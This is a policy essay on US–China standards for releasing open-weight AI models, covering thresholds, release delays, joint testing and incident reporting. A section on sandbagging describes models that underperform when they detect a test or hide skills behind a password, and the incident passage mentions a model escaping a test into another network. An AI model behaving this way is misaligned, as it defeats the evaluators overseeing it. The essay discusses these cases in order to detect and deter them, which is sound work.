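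The European code of practice and DeepSeek's policy cover nearly the same risks, but both add harmful manipulation. Washington and Beijing would find that category the hardest to agree on, because the Chinese government treats much political speech as a danger to the state. Loss of control worries both governments, but tests may miss the risk, since a model that would misbehave in use may behave well in a test. A first agreement would therefore be easier to write if its release rule covered only cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

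### Fixed and relative thresholds

The amount of computing used in training is the easiest threshold to state. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would prohibit training above fixed limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest limit would have prohibited DeepSeek's December 2024 model, V3, while the highest is about 300 times the amount used to train V3. A limit on training also applies too early for this purpose, because a model can't help criminals until someone lets them use it.

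An absolute threshold based on ability avoids that problem. A model might cross it by completing a particular simulated attack without help, or by enabling novices to do laboratory work that they can't do with a search engine. The threshold stays the same when other developers release stronger models. A relative threshold, like those in DeepSeek's levels, compares the model with what people can already use.

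The same test result can lead to opposite decisions under relative and absolute thresholds. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the larger version on practical knowledge and troubleshooting for biological work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. gpt-oss added very little by a relative threshold, but under an absolute threshold set slightly below expert level, OpenAI might have had to withhold it, and the Chinese developers should have withheld their models.

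Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a more careful relative test. Before the American start-up published its Inkling models, it asked whether they would add material risk to what existing open models already posed. It didn't treat similar test scores as enough, and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful skill easier to use. This partly fixes the problem of a weaker model that is cheaper or more convenient for criminals, but one careless release by another company still makes the test easier for everyone to pass.

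### How a delay would work

A rule based on delay is meant to ensure that defenders have acted by the time open models catch up. Software companies already handle individual flaws this way. A researcher who finds one usually gives the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before disclosing it publicly.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole models. In its game, an AI company decides when defenders and attackers get a new model, and the two sides then race to fix or exploit each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the repair, and build an exploit. Giving both sides the same model speeds both up, but the attacker still has fewer steps. Defenders gain when they have the better model while attackers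 are still using the old one. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public could use the model.

The size of the benefit in the game is uncertain because Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate each side's abilities. But their basic point doesn't depend on those estimates. A delay helps only if defenders have the new ability during it, so withholding a model from everyone achieves much less.

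Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability in June, and its developer gives defenders access that month. An open model would match it in November. If open weights must wait until six months after defenders gain access, then:

release date = the later of (date the open model is ready) and (date defenders gain access + 6 months)

The open model comes out in December, only one month later than it would have without the rule. The effect changes a good deal with the dates:

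| Defenders gain access | Open model is ready | Weights can come out | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | November | December | 1 month |
| June | September | December | 3 months |
| September | November | March | 4 months |
| June | January | January | None |

The rule would add at most about two months to the recent lag of four to seven months if defenders get access at once, so it works mainly as insurance against a sudden fall in the lag. The third row shows a loophole, in which a closed developer could hold back its open competitors by delaying defenders' access. The rule would therefore need a latest date for the wait to end, such as eight months after the closed model first goes to any customer.

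Whether a month matters can be estimated with a formula from Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. It gives the chance that a typical defender puts the model to use before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is how fast defenders deploy the model, λ is how fast attackers find a substitute by theft, copying or other means, and τ is the length of the window in years. Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, so defenders take about five months on average and attackers just over a year. A five-month window then succeeds 55 percent of the time and a six-month window 60 percent. An endless window would succeed only 72 percent of the time, because some attackers find a substitute first. If defenders worked twice as fast, a six-month window would succeed 80 percent of the time. With these values,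 money spent on helping hospitals install updates would achieve more than any extension of the window.

Commey also warns that delaying a release can hurt small defenders, who have to wait for it, while a state agency or a well-funded gang can steal the weights or buy access through a middleman. He compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best in some of them. Open weights with removable safeguards were best most often, in 43.6 percent of cases, and early access for defenders followed by release was best in 31.3 percent. These shares depend on which assumptions he chose to test, so they aren't the odds that a policy is right. The comparison does show that the case for delay depends on measurable facts, particularly how quickly defenders act.

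Defenders outside the developer's country also need access to the closed model. If the model is American and Chinese banks can't use it, the Chinese government would be holding back its own developers while only American networks became safer. The US government would have to let Chinese defenders use such a model, at least through a monitored service, or accept that the waiting period hadn't started for them.

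Delay is much less useful against biological weapons, where a six-month head start would achieve little. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas producing and distributing a defence takes years. A fixed threshold seems better for biology, and a delay seems better for hacking. A relative test seems suitable only as an exception for models that clearly add nothing to what is already public.

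### What a developer may do after the test

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes releasing models in tiers. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would let only approved researchers download it, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with patients' data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that gives them no access to the weights. To move a model to a more open tier, a developer would need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

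Letting approved users download the weights is probably the weakest tier. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. A leak like this ends the restriction altogether. Sandboxes are safer because the weights stay with the developer.

Thinking Machines suggests adding steps between closed and open release. A developer would start with a small group of users, then offer a monitored public service, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. The fine-tuning step provides many of the benefits of openness while letting the developer cut off abusers. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to favor this step. The company acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence should allow a model to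 move to the next stage.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body overseen by the federal government. Developers would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, and the review could become legally required once it worked, according to Clark in *Import AI 465*. The body would provide the examiner that the other two proposals lack, but a single review before release doesn't distinguish between models offered as a service and models offered for download.

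Combining these ideas with the thresholds above gives a fairly simple rule:

| Test result | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below every threshold | No added conditions | Publish at any time |
| Above the cyber threshold | Filters, monitoring and identity checks | Publish after the waiting period |
| Above the biological threshold | Dangerous subjects open only to vetted users | Publish only if the developer removes the ability and testers can't restore it |

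The last condition may be achievable. Thinking Machines cites early research in which removing documents about weapons from the training data made models worse at dangerous tasks but preserved their other abilities. This may work for biology because much of the field consists of particular experimental results that a model has to learn from its training data, although a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing biology for itself. The method looks less promising for hacking, judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro.

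### What testers can check before release

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can already agree on results before a model's weights are due to be released. Moonshot launched the model on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the evaluators ran only some of their tests, and they based its overall cyber score on a single public benchmark of 41 tasks. That made the score less certain than those of the other models. Clark quotes UK AISI as intending to run its full comparison once the weights were public, which is too late to affect the decision to publish them. There was also no rule for what would happen if the model scored too high.

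A proper test would start with giving testers the model's weights. A developer of open models has little reason to refuse, since it plans to publish them within weeks. Testers could then fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests and measure what it can do without its refusals. Thinking Machines did this with Inkling and also gave four outside organisations early access. For a closed model, testers could work on the developer's computers with the filters switched off.

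The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that a federal test of an open model could be obsolete within days because users immediately start changing it. This is a good objection to testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, but a weaker one to testing a version that experts have already tried to make as dangerous as possible. Still, an outsider with enough chips could improve the model through further training, as Z.ai did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Testers should therefore set the threshold some way below the level of capability they fear.

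Testers from different countries also need to measure the same thing. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes an attempt to do this by nine bodies, from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with about 700 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran every test, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different systems. An AI model graded the answers, and people in each country checked the grades.

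The models were somewhat less safe in most other languages than in English. In several languages, including Mandarin, they sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions. Human graders disagreed about borderline answers, and the group had to add a new category partway through. Friendly governments had to negotiate what counts as a refusal, so American and Chinese testers would too. They should agree on a definition before it affects the outcome for a valuable model.

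The exercise was also easier than a real inspection. The group used mostly public questions, did a single run per language, and did not name the two models in the results. A release rule needs unpublished questions, repeated runs and a score for a named model.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what outside testers should disclose so that others can rely on their work, including the exact system they tested, the tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they checked the results. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into detailed criteria for assessors. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company recommended that institutes around the world set standards through CAISI. China is unlikely to accept CAISI, an American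 agency, in that role, but its testers could still use the same methods.

Chinese and Western researchers already meet on these subjects. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of a meeting in May on research priorities, lists participants from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei, along with one from Japan's AI safety institute. A group like this could compare testing methods before the governments agree on any threshold.

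### What nobody can check afterwards

Publication is easy to observe, which gives this standard an advantage over many arms agreements. If Moonshot promises to wait until December and its weights appear in November, everyone can see that it broke the promise. Testers can also compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the published model is the one they examined. A fingerprint is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single weight produces a different string.

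After that, verification mostly ends, because nobody can observe private copies. A developer could also let its weights leak and deny responsibility. Experts could often trace a leaked model to a particular company by comparing its answers with those of the company's service, but showing that the leak was deliberate would be much harder.

### Sharing secret questions between rivals

Good test questions about weapons are dangerous to share because they reveal what the testers' government knows, and a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. American and Chinese testers could use harmless substitutes for some of them. They could test laboratory skill on a harmless virus that is about as hard to grow as a dangerous one, and hacking skill on software flaws that companies have already fixed.

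For the remaining questions, the two sides could use a sealed computer at a site they both accept:

1. Each side writes its own questions and gives the other only a fingerprint of the file.
2. The developer loads the weights, and both sides confirm the model's fingerprint.
3. The computer runs both sets of questions and releases only the scores.
4. If someone disputes a score, an agreed inspector opens the questions and checks them against the original fingerprint.

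The fingerprint stops either side from changing its questions after seeing the result, but it doesn't prove that the questions were fair. Each side would therefore have to either trust the inspector or accept a model as dangerous only when it exceeded the threshold on both sets of questions. The computer also has to be secure against both governments, which is hard because they are the world's most capable hackers. Agreeing on such a machine would probably take longer than agreeing on the harmless substitutes.

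### Models that do badly on purpose

Developers could also cheat by training a model to answer dangerous questions badly whenever the situation looks like a test, or unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Researchers call this sandbagging. A model can also sandbag without anyone intending it to, and Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro often seemed to recognise tests.

Testers can look for strange gaps in a model's abilities, such as writing excellent software but being unable to explain a simple security flaw. They can also disguise tests as ordinary work. The most promising method is further training. Researchers have built models that hide a skill behind a password, and training them on a few good examples often brought the skill back. A model that lacks the skill usually needs much more training to acquire it.

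Methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, are not yet reliable. In an exercise that UK AISI described in 2025, one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team did poorly when it could only study the models' answers. Further training recovered hidden abilities more consistently, but it also improved some models that hadn't been sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been. A release rule can avoid the question of intent by using the highest score testers obtain by any method. A developer would then gain little from sandbagging, unless it hid the ability so well that neither testers nor later users found it.

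### Incident reports and penalties

OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing an incident. Curi reports that OpenAI has proposed shared classes of incident, with standards for events both during testing and in the real world. In the United States, OpenAI also wants developers to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

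Some incidents should trigger a report automatically. Under international health rules, governments must report even a single case of smallpox. An AI equivalent might be a model that breaks out of a test and enters another organisation's network. Aviation rules also require investigations of serious near misses, with the aim of preventing accidents rather than assigning blame. Developers would probably report more if honest reports couldn't be used to penalise them.

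These schemes mostly rely on developers to notice incidents. With open models, the first to know will be a victim, a hosting company or a security firm such as CrowdStrike, so the duty to report has to extend at least to hosting companies. A useful report would name the model, its version and the host, and record whether the attacker had tried other models first. Investigators could then begin to measure how much harm permissive models add.

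Published weights can't be recalled, so a penalty has to deter the next breach. Governments could stop hosts on their territory from serving the model, exclude the developer from public contracts, and suspend its access to shared security tools. The penalty should be larger if the developer skipped the test. A developer that tested honestly but missed something should only have to fix its testing methods, because punishing it further would discourage companies from looking for problems.

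### When two states would both hold back

Suppose two states each have a developer with a model that would help criminals anywhere. Each state can restrain its developer or let it publish the model. A state gains 3 in users and prestige if only its developer publishes, but each state gains only 1 if both developers publish, because they compete for the same users. Once either model is public, criminals can use it against both states. The table gives state A's payoff and then state B's for two levels of harm. The numbers are invented.

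| Choices | Harm to each state is 5 | Harm to each state is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A publishes, B restrains | −2, −5 | 1, −2 |
| A restrains, B publishes | −5, −2 | −2, 1 |
| Both publish | −4, −4 | −1, −1 |

When the harm is 5, each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to hold back, it gets 0 by holding back and −2 by publishing. If it expects the other to publish, it gets −5 by holding back and −4 by publishing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both states prefer that neither publishes, but each needs enough confidence that the other will hold back. With these numbers, a chance of more than one in three is enough. Joint tests and advance notice of releases could provide that much confidence even if they were far from perfect.

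When the harm is 2, each state prefers to publish whatever the other does, and both end up at −1 instead of the 0 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the states have to change the payoffs to solve it, because each would publish even if it trusted the other to hold back. If a state that published alone lost market access worth 2, its payoff would fall from 1 to −1, and it would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. Paying it 2 to hold back would work equally well.

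If the harm were only 0.5, both states would gain by publishing. Most open models probably do this little harm, so a standard that covered all of them would make both countries worse off. A third state with a capable developer could also undermine an agreement by publishing, because the harm would then occur anyway and the other two would have no reason to wait. At present the agreement would need the United States and China above all, but France and any other country with a developer near the frontier would have to join before long.

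The real situation is less symmetrical than the table, because China would give up more than the United States by restraining open models. China would probably want compensation in return.

Amodei favours a global testing rule but opposes selling China powerful chips, which are the obvious thing to offer it in return for accepting a standard. He fears an authoritarian government with military superiority even more than he fears misuse by criminals, and more chips would make that superiority more likely. This is a serious objection to offering chips, because the deal would reduce the danger of misuse by increasing the danger he fears more.

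Market access is a more promising incentive. The United States could let companies host a Chinese model and use it on government contracts if it passed the common test. A ban based only on where a model comes from removes this incentive, because it shuts out Chinese developers whether or not their models pass. Washington could keep such bans for power stations and weapons, where the worry is a backdoor, and offer access elsewhere.

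Defensive tools are the inducement that states would give up the least by offering. If American companies helped Chinese hospitals repair their software, attackers everywhere would have fewer targets. In the table, though, reducing the harm from 5 to 2 makes publishing more tempting and turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, although both states would still be safer. To preserve the incentive to follow the rule, governments could share repairs with everyone but reserve early access to the best models for countries that comply.

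### Lessons from chemicals, software exports and banks

OpenAI executives often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a model. In May 2026 the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a similar body for AI that could include China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, later named aviation and financial rules as models too. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a storeroom, but AI weights can be copied in hours, and the original stays in place. Other agreements offer closer parallels.

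The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq made chemical weapons from ordinary industrial chemicals bought abroad. More than 40 governments now keep common lists of chemicals, germs and equipment, and each issues export licences under its own law. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, and under the group's guidelines they should consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This addresses the substitution problem, since a buyer whom one country turns away can't simply try the next. Governments could do the same with models. If one institute found a model above the threshold, the others would consult it before letting companies in their countries publish or host something equivalent. But China isn't a member, which shows how a group of like-minded countries can leave out an important supplier.

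The 1996 Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its control list generally exempts technology that is already in the public domain. An AI rule with the same exemption would stop applying to a model once it was published, which is another reason to test models before release. In 2013 members added controls on software for breaking into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording could cover their own work, and in 2017 members exempted people who report flaws or respond to incidents. An AI standard should include such exemptions from the start. Wassenaar members also decide by consensus, and Russia, a member, has reportedly blocked many new controls since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. AI thresholds need updating every few months, so a standard that let any member veto updates would soon be out of date.

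The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the most encouraging of the three. Its first accord, in 1988, required large international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The committee's charter gives it no legal authority, and each country writes the rules into its own law. China joined in 2009. Members review one another's laws and publish grades, and a bad grade can embarrass even a powerful member without a treaty or a court. In 2014 they rated the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant".

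Market access helped to create the accord. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on common capital rules, and foreign banks had reason to fear that they would have to meet those rules to operate in New York and London. This gave Japan and other countries a strong incentive to negotiate. Access to American and European cloud companies might have a similar effect on AI developers, though a start-up that releases its model weights for free needs a foreign host less than a bank needs a London branch.

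From 2004 the Basel Committee let large banks use their own models to estimate risk, and many produced low estimates that favored them. The committee later limited how far these estimates could fall below the result of a standard formula. AI developers likewise have an interest in finding their own models safe, so their tests should only supplement a common outside test.

### Objections to a shared standard

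Many people suspect that a standard would protect the companies that are already ahead. Large developers can pay for months of testing, while a start-up may not be able to. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and a threshold based on ability has the same effect. A public institute could also test for free. Delay is a stronger reason for suspicion, because a closed developer keeps selling its model while an open competitor waits. A fixed end date for the wait limits that advantage to a few months, and if the closed company fails to give defenders access, its competitor should no longer have to wait.

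NVIDIA's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* concedes that modified open models are difficult to trace, but opposes a ban because defenders also need advanced models. Giving approved defenders access before a delayed open release meets most of this objection. Unapproved defenders would still have to wait, so the approved list would have to be long and include small organisations.

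To poorer countries that rely on open weights, a rule written by Washington and Beijing could look like an agreement between the two leading powers to keep everyone else behind. The objection is weakest against the cyber rule, which would delay only a handful of models for a short time. These countries would also benefit more than most from the delay if they receive the defensive tools. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the American government to make safer open models a national priority, which would give these countries another source of models.

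The reply is weaker for biology. If developers can't remove the dangerous knowledge from a model, a laboratory in Nairobi might never be able to download a tool that a laboratory in Boston uses through a vetted account. Equal rules for vetting would reduce the unfairness, but the Nairobi laboratory would still depend on a foreign company and that company's government.

The last objection is that a government could sign the standard and cheat. It might secretly train stronger models for its army, or let a favoured company exaggerate its safety results. The standard wouldn't prevent secret military models, the danger that worries Amodei most. Its narrower purpose is to keep dangerous models from criminals, and a model that stays inside an army doesn't reach them. Exaggerated safety results are easier to detect, because outsiders can retest a model as soon as its weights are published. If testers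 find an ability that the developer concealed, the damage from that model is permanent, but its government will have trouble getting anyone to accept its next results.
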